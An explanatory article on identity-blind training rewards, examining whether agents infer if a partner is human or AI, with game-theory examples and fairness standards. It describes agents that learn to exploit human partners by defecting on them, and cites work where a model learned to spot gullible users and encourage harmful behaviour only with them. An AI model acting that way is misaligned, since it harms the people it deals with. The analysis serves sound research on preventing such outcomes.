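# Identity-blind rewards and whether AI agents infer if a partner is human or AI

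## How cooperation comes to depend on partner type

An identity-blind reward is a training reward that gives an AI agent the same score for the same outcomes, whether its partner is a human or an AI. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward based on the results, and learns to favour the actions that earned more. Some of these agents bargain, schedule meetings, or trade with people or other AI systems. An agent that practises mostly with AI systems may learn to cooperate with them but not with people.

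The proposed remedy is to ignore whether a partner is human or AI when computing the reward, and not to tell the agent which it is facing. Whether this works depends on what the agent can still infer from reply speed, wording or the partner's play. Few experiments test this directly with humans and AIs. Most of the evidence comes from systems that were not given some other attribute, such as a person's race or a player's individual identity, and it applies only by analogy.

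### The game

Game theorists study the problem with the prisoner's dilemma. One version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) is an exchange of caps. Two parties each hold something that the other would prefer, and each must either hand it over (cooperate) or keep it (defect). The agent's payoffs, with values that the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in 1984 and that are still common, are these:

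| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Both players face the same payoffs. Defecting always earns a player more, 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Many real interactions are repeated. In the repeated game that most researchers now study, each round leads to another with some fixed probability, so neither player ever knows that a round is the last. Repetition lets players respond to each other's earlier moves. The best-known strategy that does this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It won both of Axelrod's computer tournaments, the second in a field of 63 entries, all submitted by people who had seen the results of the first.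 Its reputation has since declined. In a later tournament close to Axelrod's design, it came fourteenth out of fifty. When players sometimes move by mistake, two tit-for-tat players get into long runs of alternating retaliation, which lower the average payoff from 3 towards 2.25.

No strategy is best against every partner. If each round has a 0.9 probability of leading to another, a game lasts ten rounds on average. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that always cooperates gets 3 a round, or 30 in all, while one that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, or 14 in all. With these payoffs, always cooperating is the best reply to tit-for-tat whenever the chance of another round is at least two in three. Against a partner that always cooperates, cooperating still yields 30, but defecting yields 50. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,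 an agent does best to defect on partners who ignore the history of play and to cooperate with partners who would answer a defection by defecting from then on.

### What the agent observes and what training rewards

Four terms from reinforcement learning describe how an agent learns such a rule. The *observation* is everything the agent receives at one step, such as the partner's last move, a message, and the time the message arrived. For an agent built on a language model, the observation is the text given to the model. The *history* is the record so far of observations and the agent's own actions. The *policy* is the rule that turns a history into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. The *reward* is the number the training process assigns after each step, in this case the payoff from the table. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward over the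 agent's training encounters, regardless of why an action earned its reward.

*Partner type* means whether the other party is a human or an AI system. A *type label* is an explicit statement of partner type, such as a flag, a name or a line in the prompt. A *cue* is any observable feature that is more common with one type than with the other, such as typing errors or replies within a second. A cue becomes a *proxy* when the agent uses it to make decisions because it carries information about partner type. If an agent responds to fast replies for another reason, such as an offer that is about to expire, reply speed is a cue but not a proxy.

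Writers on fairness often use "proxy" more loosely. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) applies it to any feature that correlates with a protected attribute, such as gender. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) is closer to the narrower sense, because it bases its account of discrimination on "proxy use", which depends on whether a system relies on the predictor. The distinction matters to auditors in practice because a conversation contains many cues, and most of them may be harmless.

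### A policy that exploits people without hostility

Suppose that nine in ten of an agent's training partners are AI systems that play tit-for-tat, and that the tenth is a person who goes on cooperating whatever the agent does. This population is invented, but its ingredients are plausible enough. People may let a bad turn pass out of politeness, or because they did not notice it. A user simulator, a language model that plays the part of a human user, may simply stay agreeable. With a 0.9 chance of another round, four policies would earn the following totals per encounter:

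| Policy | With an AI partner | With a human partner | Average in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with everyone | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Defect on everyone | 14 | 50 | 17.6 |
| Cooperate with AIs, defect on humans | 30 | 50 | 32 |
| Defect once, then go on defecting only on partners who do not retaliate | 29.3 | 48.2 | 31.2 |

An agent earns the most by cooperating with AIs and defecting on humans. It cooperates when defecting would lose it points later and defects when it wouldn't, without any dislike of people or loyalty to machines. In each encounter with a person, the agent earns 20 points more than it would have by cooperating, and the person gets nothing instead of 30 points.

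This can happen even if the people are not lenient. If each person stays for a single round while the AI systems return, defecting against people earns more reward because they have no later round in which to retaliate. If the AIs were forgiving and the people retaliated, training would instead push the agent to cooperate more with people. The direction depends on who took part in training and how they played. If no people took part, the reward never reflected how the agent treats people, and its behaviour towards them depends on how the habits it learned with AIs happen to carry over.

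Economists call this behaviour statistical discrimination. A decision-maker cannot see the quality it cares about, so it relies on a visible feature that has tended to accompany that quality. They contrast it with taste-based discrimination, an intrinsic preference for one group. In *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021) tested whether reinforcement learning produces the statistical kind. Their agents played a boat race in which six players paired off to row across a river and collect apples. Each rower could either paddle, which moved the boat fast if both did it, or flail, which was slow and cost a paddling partner half a point. Every player was purple or teal and wore a badge that identified it for that episode only, so an agent could have learned to choose partners by watching how each badge-holder rowed.

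In populations where colour correlated with rowing style, all the agents relied substantially on colour to choose partners. This bias was weaker in agents with recurrent networks, which carry information forward from earlier steps, and in agents from less biased populations, but it never disappeared.

The learners relied on colour even though it was not the most profitable strategy. In the simplified model that accompanies the experiment, with eight races and a colour that picks out a cooperator half the time, a player who goes by colour alone and never reconsiders earns 12 points. A player who starts from colour and then watches how everybody behaves earns 22.5, and one who knows every partner's conduct in advance earns 24.

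It is uncertain how far this carries over to humans and AIs. The race is a stag hunt, a game in which nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator. Its agents also chose whom to row with, whereas the worry about people is how an agent will treat a partner it already has. Still, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to rely on a visible marker even though better evidence of conduct was available. Some evidence also suggests that language-model agents favour other AIs, though the mechanism described here does not require such a preference.

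### Two things a designer can blind

A designer can hide partner type in the reward, in the observation, or in both.

Cooperation can come to depend on partner type through the reward itself. A developer who trains a fleet of agents to work as a team might reward each one with the sum of both parties' payoffs whenever its partner belongs to the fleet. With such a partner, cooperation earns 6 if the partner cooperates and 5 if it defects, while defection earns 5 and 2, so cooperation is better whatever the partner does. With people, the original payoff table still applies, and defecting is still better in a single round. Training with these rewards teaches the agent to tell the types apart. An identity-blind reward rules out this route because it must give the same number for the same outcomes, whoever the partner is.

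But the reward behind the four policies above was already identity-blind. It was the plain payoff table for both humans and AIs, and the policy that singled out humans still ranked first. Blinding the reward removes a built-in reason to discriminate, but not any reason that comes from how the partners behave.

The second measure is therefore to make observations identity-blind, which means the designer removes the partner's type label from the agent's input. The agent then can't follow the policy "cooperate with AIs, defect on humans" unless it can infer the partner's type from some other cue.

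The last policy in the table needs neither a label nor a cue. The agent defects once, cooperates once while it watches the reply, then keeps cooperating with partners who retaliated and permanently defects on those who did not. It earns 31.2 on average, compared with 30 for cooperating with everyone. People in this population fare almost as badly under this policy as under open discrimination, although the agent would treat a forgiving AI the same way. Whether a designer should object depends on what counts as *conduct*, the behaviour the designer accepts as a ground for treating a partner differently. A designer who thinks it is wrong to exploit forgiving partners will object, and will need more than an identity-blind reward to prevent it.

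### Does deleting the label delete the information?

Fairness through unawareness is the rule that a decision is fair if it does not use a protected attribute, such as race, as an input. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, distinguish this deliberate omission from cases where the data are missing. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, writes the rule as a decision function that takes a person's other features, *X*, and leaves out the protected attribute, *Z*. However, *X* may still contain information about *Z*. *Bias, Fairness, and Accountability with AI and ML Algorithms* (2021) gives American ZIP codes as a known proxy for race. Kilbertus recounts that when Amazon introduced free same-day delivery, the service area in some cities left out mainly black ZIP codes. A rule based only on ZIP codes could produce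 such a service area without using race as an input.

Removing the label that identifies a partner as human may not hide the partner's type, because the agent still receives the partner's wording, timing and moves. Each of these cues may carry little information, but together they can be strong evidence. Three independent cues, each three times as common with AIs as with humans, turn even odds into 27 to 1 odds that the partner is an AI. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* makes the corresponding point about people, using browsing history as an example of features that reveal a protected attribute only in combination.

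Unlike most lenders' scoring models, an agent can also act and observe the response. Programs were doing this in prisoner's dilemma tournaments two decades ago. One winner, Adaptive Pavlov, played tit-for-tat for six rounds, used the replies to identify which familiar strategy it was facing, and then switched to the best response to that strategy. Because tit-for-tat never defects first, this method could not distinguish an unconditional cooperator from any other partner that never defects first. An agent has to defect unprovoked to find out which of these partners it can exploit, and the last policy in the table opens with such a defection. Adaptive Pavlov classified only programs, by strategy, but an agent could use the same procedure to infer whether a partner is human or AI wherever the two tend to play differently.

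Deleting the attribute may still be worth doing, because an agent can only exploit cues that exist and are worth learning. Kilbertus acknowledges that some researchers defend unawareness in certain settings. Others, according to *Bias, Fairness, and Accountability with AI and ML Algorithms*, would rather collect the protected attribute and use it appropriately. Argument alone will not settle how much information survives deletion, so experiments that delete an attribute and then test for traces of it matter to the human–AI case.

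A designer who wants an agent to treat people no worse than AIs therefore has several tasks, in roughly this order:

1. Choose what equal treatment means, for instance equal cooperation with both types overall, or equal cooperation with partners who behaved alike.
2. Write a reward whose formula does not depend on partner type.
3. Withhold the type label from what the agent observes.
4. Find out how the agent could infer partner type from behaviour anyway.
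5. Remove the cues that give partner type away, where that is possible.
6. Test whether the agent infers partner type, and whether it acts on the inference.
7. Recognise the cases in which hiding partner type backfires, and use labels in training there.
8. Judge how much of this the evidence supports.

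## Choosing what equal treatment of human and AI partners means

Suppose an agent plays tit-for-tat with everyone, copying each partner's previous move. Its AI partners cooperate in 98% of rounds. Its human partners mean equally well, but they sometimes misread offers or press the wrong button, so they cooperate in only 80%. Assume for simplicity that both rates stay fixed whatever the agent does. From the second round on, the agent then cooperates with AIs 98% of the time and with people 80% of the time, even though it isn't told which partners are human and applies the same rule to everyone.

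Whether this is equal treatment depends on the standard, which the designer has to choose before writing a reward or planning a test. Four possible standards come from research on algorithmic fairness, which deals with decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job.

### Four standards and their formulas

In the formulas below, *T* is partner type and *C* is the event that the agent cooperates. *H* is the history the agent has observed, without any type label. *K* is conduct, the part of *H* that the designer accepts as a reason to treat partners differently.

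The least demanding standard is to have no label among the inputs, which is fairness through unawareness. The agent's probability of cooperating must depend on *H* alone, through its policy π:

P(C) = π(H)

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Fairness* that any rule that leaves out the protected attribute satisfies "fairness through unawareness". Tit-for-tat satisfies it, and so does an agent that defects against everyone who misspells a word.

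Decision parity compares overall rates of cooperation:

P(C | T = human) = P(C | T = AI)

The fairness literature calls the general version demographic parity or statistical parity. Tit-for-tat fails it, with 0.80 for one group of partners and 0.98 for the other. A designer could allow some difference between the groups. Under American employment guidelines, as Swisher describes them in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's is evidence of disparate impact. Tit-for-tat would narrowly pass that test, since 0.80 is about 82% of 0.98.

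Conduct-conditional parity compares only partners who behaved alike:

P(C | T = human, K = k) = P(C | T = AI, K = k), for every k

Equal treatment can be modeled on "equalized odds", a fairness standard that Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Among people with the same true outcome, the decision must be independent of the protected attribute. In lending, for example, applicants who would repay must have the same approval rate in both groups, and so must applicants who would default. An agent choosing its next move has no such outcome to use, so the standard is applied to the partner's past conduct instead. If conduct means the partner's last move, tit-for-tat meets the standard, because it cooperates after cooperation and defects after defection, whether the partner is human or AI.

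The counterfactual test asks whether the agent would have acted otherwise had the same conduct come from the other type:

P(C | do(T = human, K = k)) = P(C | do(T = AI, K = k)), for every k

Here *do* denotes an intervention in which someone sets the partner's type and conduct instead of waiting for them to occur. Changing the type also changes the cues that come with it, such as wording and reply speed, unless those cues count as conduct. Tit-for-tat also passes this test.

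Conduct-conditional parity and the counterfactual test can give different results. Suppose an agent haggles over prices with people and schedules meetings with AIs, and is less generous when haggling, whether its partner is a human or an AI. Its records violate conduct-conditional parity because cooperative people got less than cooperative AIs. But replacing a human haggler with an AI haggler would not change the agent's behavior, so it passes the counterfactual test. Comparing partners within the same task would remove this particular discrepancy.

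Records alone are not always enough to determine why an agent treated two partners differently. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) prove the general result that two causal structures can produce exactly the same statistics even though the protected attribute influences decisions by an objectionable route in only one of them. They add that interventions on race or gender are hard even to conceptualise. An agent's designer has an easier task, because they can edit a transcript to change whether the partner appears to be human or AI, then replay it.

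### Conduct must be less than everything the agent saw

It may seem that conduct-conditional parity becomes more exact as *K* takes in more of the history. If *K* is the whole history, however, the standard becomes empty. Two partners with identical histories give the agent identical inputs, and a policy without labels must respond to both with the same probability:

P(C | T = human, H = h) = π(h) = P(C | T = AI, H = h)

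This holds for every history *h* that both types can produce, and for every policy without labels. The agent that punishes spelling mistakes passes even though AIs rarely make them, because it would punish an AI that did.

At the other extreme, *K* is empty and conduct-conditional parity becomes decision parity. The designer has to choose a point between these extremes by specifying which parts of the history *K* includes.

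Kilbertus and colleagues call the things a designer might put on such a list *resolving variables*, which the protected attribute influences in a way "that we accept as non-discriminatory". Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjusting for department, their rate was slightly higher than men's. If department choice is treated as a resolving variable, the overall gap is not evidence of discrimination, but the admissions figures cannot establish that it should be treated as one.

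Whether the 18-point gap is acceptable depends on the same judgement. It is acceptable if a defection counts as conduct even when it was a slip. But if the designer thinks people should not lose cooperation over a slip, only deliberate defections count, and tit-for-tat discriminates. To avoid this, it would need a way to tell slips from deliberate defections, which the moves alone may not provide.

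Kilbertus and colleagues describe two attitudes to drawing up the list. A sceptic objects to every influence of the protected attribute except those that pass through a resolving variable, which in practice means listing what an agent may respond to. The "benevolent" view allows every influence except those that pass through a designated proxy, so the designer lists what the agent may not respond to. American health insurance law uses a list of permitted grounds. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) report in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that the Affordable Care Act lets insurers vary premiums by only four factors: family or individual coverage, area, age and smoking. A list of permitted grounds also suits conversational agents better, since nobody can list every feature of a conversation that might reveal that a partner is human.

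The grounds may also be matters of degree. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require similar individuals to receive similar treatment, and they make this precise with a distance *d* between individuals:

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Here *Mx* is the probability distribution over decisions for individual *x*, and *D* measures how far apart two such distributions are. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives a hiring example in which differences in job experience contribute to *d*. For partners in the repeated game, *d* could be the difference in their cooperation rates. The two types of partner would then be 0.18 apart, and tit-for-tat's treatment of them also differs by 0.18, the most the condition allows. An agent that always cooperated with partners whose cooperation rate was above 90% and always defected on those below it would violate the condition badly,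 because its treatment of the two types would differ by 1.

Dwork and colleagues want the distance to be public and open to revision, and they envisage a regulator or a civil rights organisation supplying it. The same arrangement seems right for the definition of conduct, because whoever writes the definition can word it so that almost any agent passes.

Even a sensible definition such as conduct-conditional parity can allow an agent to exploit forgiving partners. The policy from the previous section defects once and then keeps defecting only on partners who fail to retaliate. It responds only to the partner's moves, so it satisfies parity if conduct is defined as those moves. Parity requires the same response to the same conduct but does not specify which response is appropriate. A designer who wants to protect forgiving people has to add a separate rule, for instance that a partner must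 never receive less cooperation for having cooperated more.

### What it costs to close the gap

An agent can help error-prone partners by forgiving some defections. If it forgives half of them, chosen at random, it cooperates with AIs 99% of the time (98% plus half of 2%) and with people 90% of the time (80% plus half of 20%), which reduces the gap from 18 points to 9. The agent still applies the same rule to both types, so it still meets conduct-conditional parity.

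Forgiving a fraction *f* of defections leaves a gap of (1 − *f*) × 18 points. Only complete forgiveness closes the gap, but an agent that forgives every defection always cooperates, so any partner can exploit it.

The danger starts well before that. A partner might weigh gains against losses instead of keeping to a fixed rate. With the payoffs of the previous section, a single defection gains it 2 points at once (5 instead of 3). If there is another round, which has a 0.9 chance, and the agent does not forgive, the partner gets 0 instead of 3 in that round. The expected loss is therefore 0.9 × (1 − *f*) × 3, which exceeds the gain only if *f* is below about 0.26. At that level of forgiveness the gap is still 13 points. Against an agent that forgives half of all defections, a partner that always defected would earn 32 points on average, compared with 30 for always cooperating.

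An agent could reach decision parity without forgiving every defection, but only by treating the two types differently. For example, it could forgive 90% of human defections and no AI defections, which would raise its cooperation with people to 98%. This would violate conduct-conditional parity, because the agent would usually cooperate with a person who had defected but never with an AI that had. If an agent applies the same rule to both types and considers only the partner's last move, it can reach decision parity here only by ignoring that move.

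Hardt and colleagues make the same complaint about demographic parity. If repayment rates differ between groups, parity rules out even a perfect predictor of repayment. They also object that parity would let a lender accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from another, as long as the percentages matched. They note that this can happen naturally when the training data contain few members of one group. An agent that has rarely met people could fail in the same way. It might reward the AIs that cooperated but cooperate with people more or less at random, and its overall rates would still look fair.

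Decision parity also conflicts with hiding the type label, because the forgiving agent that favours people has to know who they are. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) describe a corresponding result for numerical predictions in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, crediting earlier work by Divol and Gaucher. When the protected attribute is unavailable at prediction time, the most accurate predictor that satisfies demographic parity "implicitly infers" it from the other features. Their setting has no repeated game and no partner that reacts, so the result does not transfer directly, but it suggests that penalising an agent for unequal cooperation rates while hiding the labels could give it a reason to work out who is human.

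Conduct-conditional parity is therefore the better requirement for most agents that have to reciprocate. The overall gap between the treatment of human and AI partners is still worth reporting alongside it, because it shows how much unequal treatment the chosen definition of conduct allows.

### Two readings of "the same conduct from the other type"

The counterfactual test in this section holds conduct fixed, unlike the best-known counterfactual standard in the fairness literature, which comes from Kusner and colleagues. They call a decision fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, and their definition lets everything that group membership causes change too. Wang and colleagues illustrate counterfactual fairness with a loan decision that stays the same when only the applicant's race changes, which is closer to holding conduct fixed.

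A tit-for-tat agent meets one reading of equal treatment but not the other. If a person defects by mistake, the agent defects in return. It would have responded the same way to an AI that made the same move, so it passes the test with conduct fixed. But if the partner had been an AI all along, the partner probably would not have made the mistake, and the agent would have cooperated. The agent therefore fails under the definition of Kusner and colleagues.

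Kusner and colleagues' simplest method for passing their test is to base decisions only on things that the protected attribute does not cause. This is awkward for an agent because nearly everything a partner does depends partly on what kind of partner it is. Kusner and colleagues also mention variants that let some of these effects influence decisions, and conduct-conditional standards take a similar approach.

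"Counterfactual Fairness" illustrates a danger of removing labels with an example about car insurance. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that prices by car colour alone overcharges them, even though it doesn't use race, and including race in the calculation can correct the error. Reply speed could mislead an agent in the same way. If hesitation signals reluctance to cooperate, and people are slower than AIs anyway, an agent that cannot tell the types apart will mistake ordinary human slowness for reluctance.

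*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) and *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disagree about how far this standard differs from demographic parity. For agents, the relation is fairly clear when a designer assigns partner types at random. An agent that passes the test of Kusner and colleagues must then also show equal overall cooperation rates with human and AI partners, but an agent with equal rates can still fail the test, because equal averages can hide unequal treatment of individuals.

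Either reading requires choosing which imaginary partner to compare with. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that, for comparisons involving people, one has to choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes them close to the actual one. An imaginary AI partner that makes the same moves as a person could also write the same sentences, including the typing errors, or it could write as AIs usually do. An auditor who gives the AI the person's wording will miss any discrimination that depends on wording.

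### When a cue is a proxy for partner type

Once the designer has defined conduct, many other cues remain, and the agent may use some of them for harmless reasons. The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz offer a way to sort them. They count a neutral practice as proxy discrimination if it disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because it does so, whether or not anyone intends to discriminate.

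They illustrate this with a life insurer whose algorithm charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to testing for BRCA gene variants, which raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership probably predicts claims because members are more likely to carry such variants. If the model included each applicant's genetic risk, membership would no longer help predict claims, so it is a proxy for genetic risk. Membership would still help if the model included race but not genetic risk, so it is probably not a proxy for race, even if the higher price falls mainly on African Americans.

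The equivalent question for an agent is whether a cue would still help it if it already knew the partner's type.

A defection usually helps predict a partner's next moves even when the partner's type is known, because some people and some AIs defect habitually, and many partners of both types respond to retaliation. The invented population at the start of this section is an exception, since every partner of a given type cooperates at the same fixed rate. Once the type is known, the last move predicts nothing further. If the two types are equally common, a single defection makes it ten times as likely that the partner is human as that it is an AI. An agent that used defections to forecast this population's next moves would therefore be using them as a proxy for type, even though its designer had approved defection as conduct the agent may respond to.

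Reply speed is harder to classify. Suppose people reply slowly and tend to leave after one round, so that the agent gains by defecting on slow partners. Speed is then useful because it indicates whether a partner is human or AI, which in turn indicates how long the partner will stay. Prince and Schwarcz discuss a similar chain in hiring. An algorithm that lacks data on height may infer sex from viewing habits, because sex predicts height. Once it has the heights, it has no reason to infer sex. Telling the agent how long each partner will stay could likewise make reply speed irrelevant. But the agent could still defect on people who leave early, so the designer would still have to decide whether leaving early counts as conduct.

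Spelling errors look like the clearest proxy for being human. They are presumably more common among people, and once a partner's type is known, they usually do little to help predict whether it will cooperate. They could still reflect carelessness, and careless people may defect by accident more often. Insurers face a similar question about credit scores, which critics regard as a proxy for race and income. Prince and Schwarcz think much of the available evidence suggests that the scores instead reflect how careful policyholders are. Checking whether spelling errors predict defection among human partners alone would show whether they are more than a proxy.

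Barocas and Selbst, whom Prince and Schwarcz quote, use the term "proxy" more broadly, to include criteria that are "genuinely relevant" to a decision and happen to reveal group membership. Prince and Schwarcz object that this groups together cues that correlate with group membership only by chance and cues that are predictive because of that correlation. They count only the second kind as proxies. The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), which they cite. An employer had fired a worker whose pension was about to vest. The court held that years of service are distinct from age, although the two are correlated, but said the case would be different if the employer had targeted employees by pension status because it assumed they were older.

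Swisher's test uses only the decisions and measures how much they reveal about group membership. He prefers this to debating what is "really" a proxy, because an employer can always answer that a ZIP code predicts commuting time. The measure is mutual information, which is zero bits if the decisions reveal nothing and one bit if they perfectly identify the members of two equally large groups. In his example, a hiring system recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. That gives about 0.278 bits, well above his illustrative ceiling of 0.1 bits.

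With equal numbers of human and AI partners, a single tit-for-tat decision in this section's example carries about 0.07 bits, which would fall below the ceiling. Forgiving half of all defections reduces this to 0.03 bits. But an agent makes many decisions about the same partner. Over ten rounds, the nine moves in which tit-for-tat copies its partner carry a total of about 0.47 bits, far above the ceiling, even though the agent applies the same rule to everyone. Swisher does not offer mutual information as a universal measure of fairness. When an agent reciprocates, the measure reflects differences in how people and AIs behave as well as any difference in how the agent treats them.

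## Designing a reward that does not depend on partner type

A standard of equal treatment affects training only through the reward. The simplest reward is the agent's own payoff. Other rewards also count the partner's payoff, which can reduce how much the agent gains from knowing whether its partner is a human or an AI.

### Four forms of reward

In these formulas, *x* is the agent's payoff and *y* is its partner's.

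| Form | Reward |
|---|---|
| Own payoff only | x |
| Partner-weighted | x + w·y |
| Group total | x + y |
| Inequity aversion | x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0) |

With *w* = 0.5, a point for the partner counts as half a point for the agent. Setting *w* = 1 gives the group total, which in larger groups is the sum of everyone's payoffs. Inequity aversion, from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, subtracts α for each point the agent is behind its partner and β for each point it is ahead.

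Social choice theorists call a voting rule anonymous if exchanging ballots between voters never changes the result. An identity-blind reward *R* meets the equivalent condition for partner type:

R(x, y, T = human) = R(x, y, T = AI), for every x and y

All four forms satisfy this condition if *w*, α and β are the same for both types. The earlier fleet reward violates it because *w* is 1 for the developer's own agents and 0 for people. A stricter version of anonymity would also require the reward to stay the same if the agent and its partner swapped payoffs. The group total meets this requirement and the agent's own payoff does not, but treating humans and AIs equally doesn't require the stricter version. An agent that bargains on someone's behalf may have to put that person's payoff first.

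The forms lead to quite different behaviour in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Against a partner that cooperates, a partner-weighted agent earns 3 + 3*w* by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so it does better to cooperate only if *w* is above 2/3. Against a partner that defects, it earns 5*w* by cooperating and 1 + *w* by defecting, so it does better to cooperate if *w* is above 1/4. An agent with *w* = 0.5 does best by defecting against cooperators and cooperating with defectors.

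Inequity aversion can avoid this. Defecting on a cooperator earns 5 − 5β, which is less than the 3 points for cooperating if β is above 0.4. Cooperating with a defector earns −5α, which is always worse than the 1 point for defecting. So with β above 0.4, the agent does best by matching its partner's move.

*Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) proposes a narrower penalty. Two agents take turns choosing between a safe option and a lottery. The agent choosing loses points only if it picks the lottery and its partner then receives less than the lottery's expected value. The penalty depends on the agent's choice and its partner's payoff, so it too can be the same for human and AI partners.

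### Experiments with partner-regarding rewards

The experiments below used only AI agents as partners. They show how each reward affects cooperation, but not how the agents would treat people.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models on a game called Trust-and-Split, in which two players exchange messages and then propose how to divide some coins. Each coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and each player has the higher value in about half the rounds. Over many rounds, both do best if the player who values the coins more always takes them all. Agents trained on their own payoff demanded all the coins every time and averaged 27.5 a round against each other. Agents trained on the group total averaged 49.9, close to the maximum. But against the greedy agents, these cooperative agents got only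 17.5, while the greedy agents got 50.6.

Piche and colleagues also used Advantage Alignment, which taught most of their agents to reciprocate. When reciprocal agents played greedy ones, they earned 26.2 to their partners' 30.0, so they lost little. Against agents trained on the group total, they earned 44.9 to 37.1, although results varied considerably between training runs. In a related game without messages, they beat partners that always cooperated by 134 to 102.7. If people tend to be more lenient than AIs, agents trained this way might exploit people more, even with no information about partner type.

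A designer may not need to reward each agent with the full group total to get cooperation. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, looked for the smallest amount of reward sharing that would make selfish agents cooperate. In a game where seven agents gather apples, the group's total reward averaged 295 when each agent counted every other agent's reward a third as much as its own. When that weight was 0.4, the total averaged 540, and the next two larger weights did no better. The threshold depends on the game, so a designer would have to find it again for each new task.

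A group can also earn a high total while dividing the work unequally. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained groups of five agents on Clean Up, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. The most productive reward added a weighted average of the other agents' payoffs to each agent's own. With this reward, the group collected 1,530 apples, but the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. With a version of inequity aversion, the group collected about 12% fewer apples, but each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and took about a fifth of the apples. The more productive reward would not prevent a person in such a group from becoming the permanent cleaner.

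Inequity aversion can also fail. When Mohamed and colleagues gave agents access to each other's true rewards and strongly penalized being ahead, the agents stopped eating apples. This happened because an agent that had just eaten looked far ahead of one that was cleaning, even though the cleaner would soon have apples too.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) had earlier found, in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, that the penalty for being ahead was more useful in Clean Up, while the penalty for being behind was more useful in Harvest, where agents must avoid eating apples faster than they regrow. In Harvest, the penalty for being behind led agents to punish those who took too much, and it helped even when only one agent in five had it. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*,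 combined concern for others' payoffs with concern for equality and obtained higher and more equal rewards than inequity aversion alone produced.

All these rewards except the agent's own payoff require a value for *y*. Mohamed and colleagues point out that a simulation can supply another agent's reward, but nobody can read a person's reward that way. They instead have each agent learn a model of its own reward and apply it to what others do. In Clean Up, this worked about as well as using the true rewards. The learned model cannot recover the true reward of a partner with different tastes, such as an agent that values apples twice as much.

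A reward that uses the same formula for people and AIs can still depend on partner type if the developer measures *y* differently for each. Suppose *w* is 0.8 for everyone, but the developer reads AIs' payoffs from logs and estimates people's payoffs from a survey that captures only three-quarters of their value. The effective weight on people is then 0.6, below the 2/3 needed to make cooperating with a cooperator worthwhile in a single round. The agent therefore gains by defecting on cooperative people but not on cooperative AIs.

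### What it is worth to know the partner's type

Even with accurate measurements, a reward that ignores partner type can still produce a policy that depends on it, because training favours telling humans and AIs apart if they respond differently.

Experiments with other hidden attributes have produced this effect. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents with diverse partners, and the agents learned to work out during an encounter how best to respond to each one. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports that training improved language models' ability to infer other players' hidden roles from discussion, and that the improvement depended on the reward.

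In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. Some users, whose backgrounds suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, gave high ratings when it encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when these users made up 2% of the population, the model learned to recognise them from context and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. A model could likewise learn to infer whether its partner is human or AI, and treat the two differently, wherever partner type predicts which responses earn reward.

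The *value of information* measures how much there is to gain. It is the expected return when the agent knows the partner's type, minus the best expected return when it does not:

VoI = Σ P(t) · max G(π, t) − max Σ P(t) · G(π, t)

Here *P(t)* is the share of partners of type *t*, and *G(π, t)* is the total reward that policy π earns with such a partner. Both maxima are over policies, and both sums are over types. The agent can choose a different policy for each type in the first term, but must use one policy for all partners in the second. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) makes the same comparison and traces the idea to Howard (1966). It defines a variable as having value of information if observing it would raise the highest return the agent can achieve.

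Consider a game of ten rounds with the usual payoffs. Half the partners are humans who always cooperate. The other half are AIs that cooperate until the agent defects, then defect for the rest of the game. The agent can either always cooperate or always defect. With a partner-weighted reward, it earns these totals:

| Policy | With a human | With an AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 + 30w | 30 + 30w | 30 + 30w |
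| Always defect | 50 | 14 + 9w | 32 + 4.5w |

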